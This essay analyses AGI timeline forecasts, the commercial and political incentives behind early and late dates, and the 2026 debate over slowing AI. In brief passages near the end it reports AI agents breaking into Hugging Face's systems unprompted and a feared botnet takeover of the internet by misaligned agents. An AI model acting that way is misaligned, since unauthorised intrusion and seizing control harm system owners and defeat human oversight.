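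The institute asked for a year, and that form of question produced the earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. The panel's dates might have been later if the institute had asked for the probability of AGI by 2035 or 2050.

The AGI question also asks panellists to predict their own vote, and an earlier question of this sort caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. Its announcement reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised that interpretation. Someone certain that progress would not be rapid, but who expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected both the report and the announcement. The AGI question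 is better because the chance that a majority will agree is a probability, though only of how the panel will vote.

Most participants changed their minds little when asked the same question months later. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down, so the small average rise reflects larger shifts in both directions.

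*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed completely, a wide range of possible outcomes would remain.

### When the groups argue

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether superforecasters and specialists could agree about threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts, then spent months reading each other's reasons, arguing in teams and revising their numbers, but this brought them little closer to agreement.

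Grace and colleagues quote the results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. It was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among the 15 people who studied existential risk in general. The medians for the experts and specialists are imprecise because there were so few of them. The 95% interval for the AI experts ran from 0.49% to 10%, but even its lower end was above the superforecasters' median.

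If the groups had differed only because one side lacked information, months of exchanging it should have narrowed the gap. One explanation for the gap is that people who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks. Another is that superforecasters developed their skills on short-range political and economic questions, where predicting little change is usually right. The tournament results don't show which explanation is correct, and the outcome won't settle the matter for decades.

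Superforecasters and experts can roughly agree on when AGI will arrive, even though their predecessors disagreed sharply about what would follow. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The panelists were different people from their predecessors, answering a different question four years later.

### Metaculus and its criteria

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and update their probabilities whenever they like. The site scores forecasts once a question resolves. It has two main AGI questions.

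The easier question, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can, among other things, pass for human in a text conversation, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a system that can pass for human in a longer conversation with judges trying to expose it, score high on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car with a robot. On 26 July 2026, the site's median dates were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

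Neither list includes holding a job, which is probably the main reason Metaculus's dates are earlier than the panel's. But a narrow condition can also delay a date. An AI that did all the world's office work but couldn't assemble a model car would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and fail the harder Metaculus question. Someone must also run the tests, which can add further delay.

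The medians have moved both ways. Grace and colleagues give Metaculus's median as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. It was about 2033 by early 2026 and late 2032 by July, assuming that all four figures refer to the harder question. Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, the expected wait on questions of this kind fell from 50 years to five. A headline writer who looked at only a few months could report that forecasters were becoming more excited or less, depending on the months.

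A forecast that updates continuously has a clear advantage over a survey that takes 21 months to appear. But the forecasters choose themselves, and people who find AGI interesting are the most likely to answer questions about it. They can also see the crowd's current forecast before they enter their own.

### When money is at stake

Sarma and colleagues discuss prediction markets alongside platforms like Metaculus, but nobody buys or sells anything on Metaculus. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens by a certain date. A price of 30 cents is often read as a 30% chance of the event. Traders have a reason to act on what they know, and they have to put up money to make a bold prediction. Someone who buys contracts to make AGI look imminent gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by betting against them.

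These advantages are weakest for distant events. Suppose everyone agrees on a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and savings earn 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 in nine years if AGI has arrived, and earns no interest in the meantime, is then worth only about 35 cents. A reader who treated the price as a probability would think traders gave AGI a 35% chance.

The price a trader will pay for a contract on AGI's arrival can also differ from how likely they think it is. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has little reason to bet that it will arrive, because the winnings would be of no use. An office worker who fears losing a job to AI might pay more than the contract is worth, as a kind of insurance. The market still needs a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived.

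Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as another informed bet, made by people with "skin in the game". But it is a much vaguer bet, because investors can profit without being right about when AGI will arrive. A data centre can make money if AI products sell well, even if those products never amount to AGI, and a shareholder can profit by selling to someone more optimistic.

### Whether the polls are neutral

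The people who answer large polls have careers, opinions and blind spots, just as company heads do, so their forecasts aren't neutral either. But their forecasts can be clearly different: Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

People who expect a technology to advance a long way are more likely to make a career of it, so AI researchers may lean towards early dates. The superforecasters are a useful check because most of them don't work in AI. If optimism about their own field explained the experts' dates, the superforecasters should give later ones, but they don't. The public does expect slower progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio, but that could reflect either less enthusiasm or less knowledge.

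The check is imperfect because superforecasters read what the experts write. Surveys, forecasting platforms and computing-power models are also less independent than Sarma and colleagues believe. They think the methods' common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the evidence. But the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about METR's chart, and Metaculus users can look up the surveys and models before they forecast. Part of the agreement probably comes from everyone consulting the same few sources.

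Low response rates are a more common complaint. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had not bothered to open it. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and that only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Excluding everyone who had thought more than a little about those effects did not change the median estimate of extinction risk.

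Her reply is convincing about extinction, but it is only indirect evidence about dates. She found that people who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

The risk is much greater when organisers recruit through people they know. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented, all of which Palisade admits. The interviews are useful because participants give reasons for their views, but they can't show how common those views are.

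Many survey respondents work in the industry they are making predictions about, or hope to, but they disagree about how fast it should move. In the 2024 survey, 34% said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current speed. A group this divided is unlikely to be shifting its forecasts to support one policy. The survey may also include too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents. If these employees share their employers' expectations, their underrepresentation makes the survey's predicted date later.

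Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, have their own views on advanced AI and support work on its risks. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to make the sample less biased. Sceptics can use the published questions and anonymised answers to recalculate the results, which is better protection than her assurance, but they can't learn from them what a different team would have asked.

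Some panellists have publicly committed themselves on when AGI will come. The panel's vote decides whether AGI exists, and a researcher who has spent years saying that it is far off might be slow to agree that it has arrived. A large panel limits the influence of any one member. The institute also collects written reasons, which make it easier to tell a considered forecast from a repeated public stance, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them. But if many members are reluctant to declare AGI, or eager to, neither the panel's size nor the written reasons will remove that bias from the date.

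Experts may also answer questions outside their expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views in between. When only people with relevant expertise rated the severity of each of 24 risks, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, it came 8th. The two questions weren't identical, but the difference suggests that people give more weight to whatever is most familiar when they answer outside their specialty. Nearly everyone who estimates an AGI date is doing so, because the date depends on economics, chip supply and the details of every profession as well as on AI.

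Grace and colleagues admit that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to dominate the results, but few of the dates come from people who had considered the question in depth.

The usual remedy is to ask trained forecasters as well, and to include short-range questions whose answers will soon be known. The Forecasting Research Institute does both. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The best 80% time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so it had to double about 2.4 times to reach eight hours. Even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, 196.5 days, that takes until August 2027, which is earlier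 than both medians. (Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of just over three hours.) Some panellists may have expected progress to slow sharply, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon, and others may not have done the calculation.

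## The argument that early dates serve commercial interests

The heads of AI companies predict AGI much sooner than most of the people in these polls do, and critics of the industry attribute the difference to money. They argue that executives gain by predicting an early date, whether or not they have good grounds for it. If AGI is only a few years away, a company that might build it is worth far more than its current sales would justify, and investors and talented staff hurry to join. Its losses look like the cost of getting there first, and governments come to see it as indispensable.

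In early June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. Its latest private funding round had raised $65 billion and valued it at just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined stake at about 10% of the company, or roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 1% change in the share price would change the value of that stake by about $1.5 billion.

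SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had listed in June. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in the end. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI also filed confidentially, at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI is now more likely to list in 2027, but Greg Brockman says only that the company will go public when the time is right (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Because the filing is confidential, outsiders can't read what OpenAI tells regulators about AGI.

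### Valuation

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, counting employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Such a price assumes a great deal about the future, but it doesn't have to assume AGI. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and investors often pay a lot for growth like that. (The company warned them not to expect it to last. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes it as not expecting revenue to "continue to grow at comparable rates".)

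In the weeks before the listing, estimates of Anthropic's value followed ordinary financial news. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and discussions moved to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. The same day, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the price depended mainly on how soon AGI will arrive, the finding should have raised it. The estimates fell instead, though this is weak evidence because the falling market could have hidden such an effect.

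AGI, or something close to it, is part of what Anthropic offered its shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It also concedes that new models could then appear too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The plan is a company target, so it gives no odds of success. Anthropic was bolder in 2025, when it predicted that powerful AI would emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027" (quoted in Sarma and colleagues).

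### Capital and staff

In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure. He declared that AGI was coming "very, very soon" while seeking confidence in the project. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with his words. Son was one of the investors, though, so he may simply have been giving his reasons for investing.

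Predictions like his help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware, according to *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP. But companies also cite growth and revenue to investors. When OpenAI sought money in October 2026, it told investors that growth had accelerated since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to one of Reuters' sources. Nobody has measured how much less investors would invest if they heard only about sales.

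There is less evidence about staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggests in Barfield's report that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. If so, early dates probably help companies recruit. His suggestion also offers a more innocent explanation of the early dates, which is that optimistic staff will make optimistic predictions even when they aren't trying to sell anything.

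### Losses and commitments

Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). About $72 billion of that loss was an accounting charge, so Anthropic has less need of a grand promise to excuse it than its size suggests. The company had raised money partly by issuing notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed the holders rose as the company became more valuable. Zvi points out that Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion.

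Future spending supports the argument better. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. Spread evenly, they would cost $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue came to $67 billion at an annual rate, which would just about cover them. Zvi puts all of its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would require considerably higher sales. Anthropic therefore has to persuade investors that it will keep growing, but it could do so with useful products that fall well short of AGI.

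In June, before these figures were public, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time* that Anthropic and OpenAI, which were planning to list, had to sell shares before people tired of the story that AGI was almost here. He also reported a harsher view, which he doesn't share, from Bank of America's chief strategist, Michael Hartnett, that the listings let early investors pass years of accumulated risk to the public. Anthropic's offering gives Hartnett's view little support so far. About 956 million of the 980 million shares sold were new, so existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the total, though they may sell more later. Alberto thinks that the executives sincerely believe in superintelligence by 2027, but that their sincerity shouldn't reassure the pension funds that would share the losses if they are wrong.

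### Governments

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, argues that the American government has become the industry's "chief enabler". It says officials under both Biden and Trump used investment, executive authority and a reluctance to regulate to keep American companies ahead in a race to AGI. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate and a vote in the House of Representatives for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

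Government support is real, but it is difficult to tell how much of it depends on the prospect of AGI. The institute's own historical example suggests that governments will fund AI without that prospect. In the 1980s, before the term "AGI" was in use, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative because it hoped for military uses, saw opportunities for private companies and worried about Japan. Being a leading AI company does not guarantee the government's favour either, since Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon this year over the military use of its models.

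### What the critics argue separately

The AI Now Institute is mainly concerned with how the promise of AGI affects debate. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that could solve any problem appears to justify any sacrifice made to build it. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. This is a good criticism of Schmidt's reasoning, but it doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives.

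The institute is less careful about dates. It writes that AI companies constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but the shortest timeline it quotes later in the same chapter is "as little as two years". In a note, it cites the head of Google DeepMind as saying five to ten years. It also relies on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers could still expect AGI soon from a different approach.

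Hanna and Bender object to the term "AGI" itself, arguing that it has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their finances or their ideology. They note that Mark Zuckerberg has admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Their complaint is fair against executives who say "AGI soon" without defining it, but much weaker against the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project, which define what they are forecasting. Hanna and Bender also conclude that the term "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", but the vagueness of a term can't establish whether such a technology is imminent.

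*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) emphasises how long the promise of AGI can last. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a short time and then usually disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check it now, and it can keep attracting money for years. Vagueness about what the technology is for also helps, because the promise of general intelligence can change its meaning instead of plainly failing, as a promise about a specific product such as insulin can. Belsunces Gonçalves gives venture capital a central role because its investors speculate on technologies that don't exist yet and choose companies that might grow enormously before they make a profit.

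This describes Altman's "thousands of days" well but fits near-term predictions badly, because anyone who names 2027 will soon be shown right or wrong, provided the event is defined. The period Anthropic named, "late 2026 or early 2027", has already begun. Belsunces Gonçalves would presumably reply that the company can reinterpret "powerful AI" when the time comes, which is a reason to write down the definition beforehand.

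Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, makes the simplest case in *Promises are cheap*, a post he wrote after Microsoft's head of AI made large promises in the *Financial Times*. He argues that executives have discovered they can make predictions without consequence, and that Elon Musk showed them how to profit from this by promising a million robotaxis in 2020 while Tesla's shares traded at a very high multiple of its earnings. Tesla was already a listed company when Musk made his promise, which suggests that the threat of shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements does not reliably make executives more careful. Marcus wants newspapers to report a speaker's conflicts of interest and past predictions alongside each new one, and to seek independent opinions more often.

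Predictions of AGI often come with warnings of disaster, which Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, considers a sales strategy. In Barfield's report, he imitates a company claiming that its technology is "so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on that company. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that warnings about existential risk portray AI as all-powerful and so attract users and investors, whatever the person giving the warning intends.

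Anthropic's registration statement allows a partial check of Kersting's theory. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its risk factors run to nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic also presents its approach to these risks as unlike that of a typical company, as Kersting would expect. But companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Zvi, who takes the danger seriously, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as normal as possible. If the company expected talk of extinction to raise its share price, it would probably have said more about it.

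### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the timing of AGI also directly affected a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. This gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to prefer a later date, apart from what either company wanted shareholders to believe.

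In December 2024 the press reported a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI by a financial test, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Both the AI Now Institute and Hanna and Bender cite it as evidence of what AGI means to the people selling it. The test is more definite than the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. But a very popular product that did one job well could pass it, while an AI able to do any office job might fail if competition drove its price down to cost. People who heard an OpenAI executive predict AGI at the time would have had no reason to think the term referred to profits.

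In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI, which stood to gain from such a declaration, would no longer have the final say. The panel would still need a definition of AGI, and would face much the same difficulties as the Forecasting Research Institute's vote.

### Four replies

Commercial interest can't explain the views of people who held them before they could profit from them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later joined Google, predicted in 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, long before investors could buy shares in a company that promised it. Such cases show that people can reach an early date honestly, but not that the predictions we now hear are a fair sample of opinion. Investors fund founders who expect a great deal from the technology, and that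 money helps the founders publicize their views. Equally honest researchers who expect little don't start AGI companies. The public would therefore hear mostly early dates even if every speaker were sincere.

Forecasters without company ties give this reply better support, but they agree with company leaders less than it requires. The AI Futures Project and Metaculus's users also give fairly early dates, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters, who have no evident reason to help sell AI shares, give much later ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also warn that people with a stake in AI companies may try to move prices in prediction markets, which is easiest for wealthy traders when a question is about the distant future and few people trade on it. Forecasters whom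 no AI company pays may still depend on the companies for information about unreleased models.

Executives have also acted in ways that seem bad for business. In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and companies have held back models they considered unsafe. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release new systems, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". By Marcus's standard, this is another promise that is easy to make. Zvi reads the registration statement as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. An industry-wide slowdown would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

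The promise is more believable because the founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so impatient investors can't outvote them. The cloud contracts make it less believable, because Anthropic owes most of the money however slowly it releases products. Withholding a finished model is stronger evidence than a speech because the company gives up sales. But it is evidence that the company thinks the model is dangerous, and a model can be dangerously good at breaking into computers without being close to doing most intellectual work.

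The last reply is that companies stake enormous sums on their predictions. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year, and compare it with Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, which received about $500 million over a decade. Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers. Managers who secretly expected AI to stagnate would be reckless to sign such contracts.

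However, the bet is smaller than it looks. Most of the money comes from outside investors and customers, and little from the people making the predictions. Google and Amazon, which own shares in Anthropic, can also get part of their investment back as payment for cloud services. The contracts, like AI investments in general, could pay off without AGI. Lenders don't treat success as assured either. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

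As Sarma and colleagues note, the evidence can also be circular, because the firms making the predictions are the firms doing the spending. Someone who cites both an executive's forecast and the same company's data centres as evidence for early AGI has counted one belief twice. Even an early date predicted purely to attract investment could help to bring AGI closer, because the money it raises buys computing power, which improves the models.

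### Why an interest does not refute a claim

The chain explains why an executive might predict early AGI without good evidence. It contains no information about how fast AI is improving, so it can't show that the prediction is false. What it can do is reduce how much the prediction tells us. The standard rule for updating a probability shows by how much:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of hearing the prediction if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

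Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and hears a well-informed expert with nothing to gain predict it. Suppose also that this expert had an 80% chance of making that prediction if AGI were coming by then, and a 20% chance if it weren't. The prediction then multiplies the reader's odds by 4 and raises the estimate to 50%. An executive with shares to sell might have a 95% chance of making the same prediction if AGI were coming by 2030, and a 76% chance if it weren't. The executive's prediction would multiply the original odds by only 1.25 and raise the estimate to about 24%. If the executive would make the prediction in any case, the estimate stays at 20%.

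However strong the speaker's commercial interest, a prediction of early AGI is no reason to think early AGI less likely than before, unless the speaker is more likely to make that prediction when AGI is far away than when it is near. A critic who infers a late date from an executive's motives therefore makes the same kind of mistake as an investor who takes the executive's word. The same applies to critics' own interests. Hanna and Bender recommend their book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, but that doesn't make them wrong about Stargate.

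It would be more informative if the executive in the example declined to predict AGI by 2030. The reader's estimate should then fall from 20% to about 5%, because someone with so much to gain from the prediction would keep quiet mainly when the evidence was poor. Admissions that hurt the speaker, such as OpenAI's figures on its agents' failures, deserve extra weight for a similar reason.

The calculation applies only to a statement that readers have to take on trust because they can't check the data and reasoning behind it.

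## Political interests behind early and late dates

A government that expects AGI in two years has reason to act now, while one that expects it in 2060 can wait. People who want governments to act or wait therefore have a reason to prefer a particular date, even if they have no financial stake. Sarma and colleagues match common policies to dates. AGI by the early 2030s calls for urgent investment in safety, and AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s calls for building up capacity steadily. People who expect it in the 2050s or later usually favour rules for today's narrower systems and worry about the cost of preparing too much. An advocate can reverse this reasoning by starting with a policy and looking for a date that supports it.

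### The dates that suit each side

Early dates help safety campaigners, because few politicians will restrict a profitable industry over a danger forty years away. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Universities and think tanks also gain, since an urgent and confusing danger makes their advice more valuable. But some campaigners doubt that dates persuade anyone. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* argues that timelines cause panic and invite people "to quibble with the forecasts" instead of facing the evidence.

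People who see AI as a national race also need AGI to be close, because a lead of a few months matters little if the race lasts another thirty years. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Trump named no year, but the slogan is not very persuasive unless someone is about to win.

AI companies may prefer rules about AGI to rules about the products they already sell. According to the forum post *AGI Hype*, it's unclear which rules would have suited the industry better if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, rules for today's products would have limited the companies' power, while rules for AGI would have barely affected those products. The post calls AGI a "policy red herring" that draws legislators' attention away from copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. This argument depends on AGI rules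 costing companies nothing until AGI arrives, but some rules now under discussion, such as mandatory outside testing, would cost them money immediately. One reader questioned whether legislators have to choose, since rules against present harms might help prevent similar but greater harms from AGI.

A late date suits opponents of regulation, who can argue that rules are premature. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research would be counterproductive. He also called the debate about existential risk "very premature" while nobody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Meta was giving away models that regulation might have restricted, though LeCun also had long-standing technical reasons for his doubts.

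These pairings don't always hold. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus dismissed near-term dates but still called for much more work on safety, because even ten to twenty years is "not a lot". Trump's slogan and the Anthropic researchers' warning both imply that the stakes are close but support opposite policies. What someone wants from the government is therefore a poor guide to the date they believe in.

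### How a community can drift towards early dates

Such preferences can shift a whole community's forecasts without anyone lying. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, argued this in her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She thought the technical case for early AGI was weak and wanted to explain why so many people around her accepted it.

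Taylor's first explanation is that predictions of early AGI attract funding and attention. Some people who made such predictions also said that they had to keep their reasons private, because publishing those reasons might help somebody build AGI sooner, so outsiders could not check them. Taylor also pointed to fear of rivals. In a passage that Griffes (2019) picked out when sharing the essay, she described the belief that "Others (DeepMind, China, whoever)" will soon build AGI, so "We" must build it first and discuss strategy in private. She thought such claims relied on "scary stories, not historically validated threat models". Her last explanation was social pressure on critics such as Marcus, whom other researchers scolded on Twitter for criticizing deep learning.

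Readers disputed almost every part of this argument. One objected that "scam" suggests fraud, when Taylor was mostly describing unconscious bias. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows it is one. The same reader thought one could write an equally convincing essay about pressure towards late dates. Another reader pointed out that in 2019 many prominent AI researchers publicly said AGI was far away, and that some feared hype would lead to a collapse in funding, as it had before. Taylor's example was also weak, because a researcher she had quoted criticising Marcus replied that she had left out the context and that he was even more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was.

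A forecaster who can't safely publish every reason for a prediction can still publish the probabilities and say how much of the case depends on private reasons and how much on ordinary evidence, such as past rates of progress. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust.

Six years later, a participant in the discussion wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that AI's promoters had been right in 2019 to think people underrated it. Taylor's mechanism is still plausible, but we can't infer from it how far opinion drifted, or whether the people who resisted the drift ended up closer to the truth.

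### Marcus's charge against the campaigners

Taylor thought that talk of early AGI misled the community. Marcus argues that it also helped the companies that safety campaigners wanted to restrain. He says the campaigners gave AI companies free publicity by announcing that large language models were about to change the world, and that this publicity was more persuasive because the campaigners seemed independent of the industry. In his view, they also helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival.

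Marcus's main example is the Pentagon. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then turned to OpenAI, which signed what Marcus calls a "weak, loophole-laden contract". Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the campaigners expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and never considered what impulsive or ideological officials would do with the same information.

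The charge is hard to test. Marcus himself says only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible for Hegseth's aggression. The companies were also advertising themselves, and a military can want a useful tool without expecting AGI. Landau Taylor criticised the campaigners' strategy before Marcus did, in *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*. One reader, who also expects AGI fairly late, complained that Landau Taylor dismissed timeline forecasts by putting the burden of proof on one side.

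Marcus's charge could be right even if the early dates are right, because an accurate warning about a powerful weapon may also attract buyers. But he puts much of the blame on exaggeration, citing a list of the models' failings that he wrote in summer 2025. Part of that list is now out of date. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems although nobody had told them to. The models may still be as unreliable as he says, but the campaigners were warning partly about unreliable agents that act alone.

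### The slowdown dispute of 2026

Campaigners, companies and governments used claims about timing in the argument over whether to slow AI down. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he wanted lawmakers to keep up.

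On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling its pace. They gave no date and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could therefore sign without agreeing on whether the time to act had come, and complains that many opponents ignored the distinction. Gold (2026) also missed it in a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, writing that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

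OpenAI welcomed the idea but kept the timing vague. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*, it said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which a company can agree to without changing what it does today.

Amodei made a much more urgent claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to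 make models safer.

Amodei gave no date for AGI, but his whole argument depended on timing. He said that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. As recently as January, he had criticised "doomerism", including calls for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By his account, the evidence then changed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing, though he chose to take the worries at face value. Amodei's stated reasons can at least be checked,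 since METR and others investigated the Hugging Face attack and METR later measured Anthropic's acceleration from the inside.

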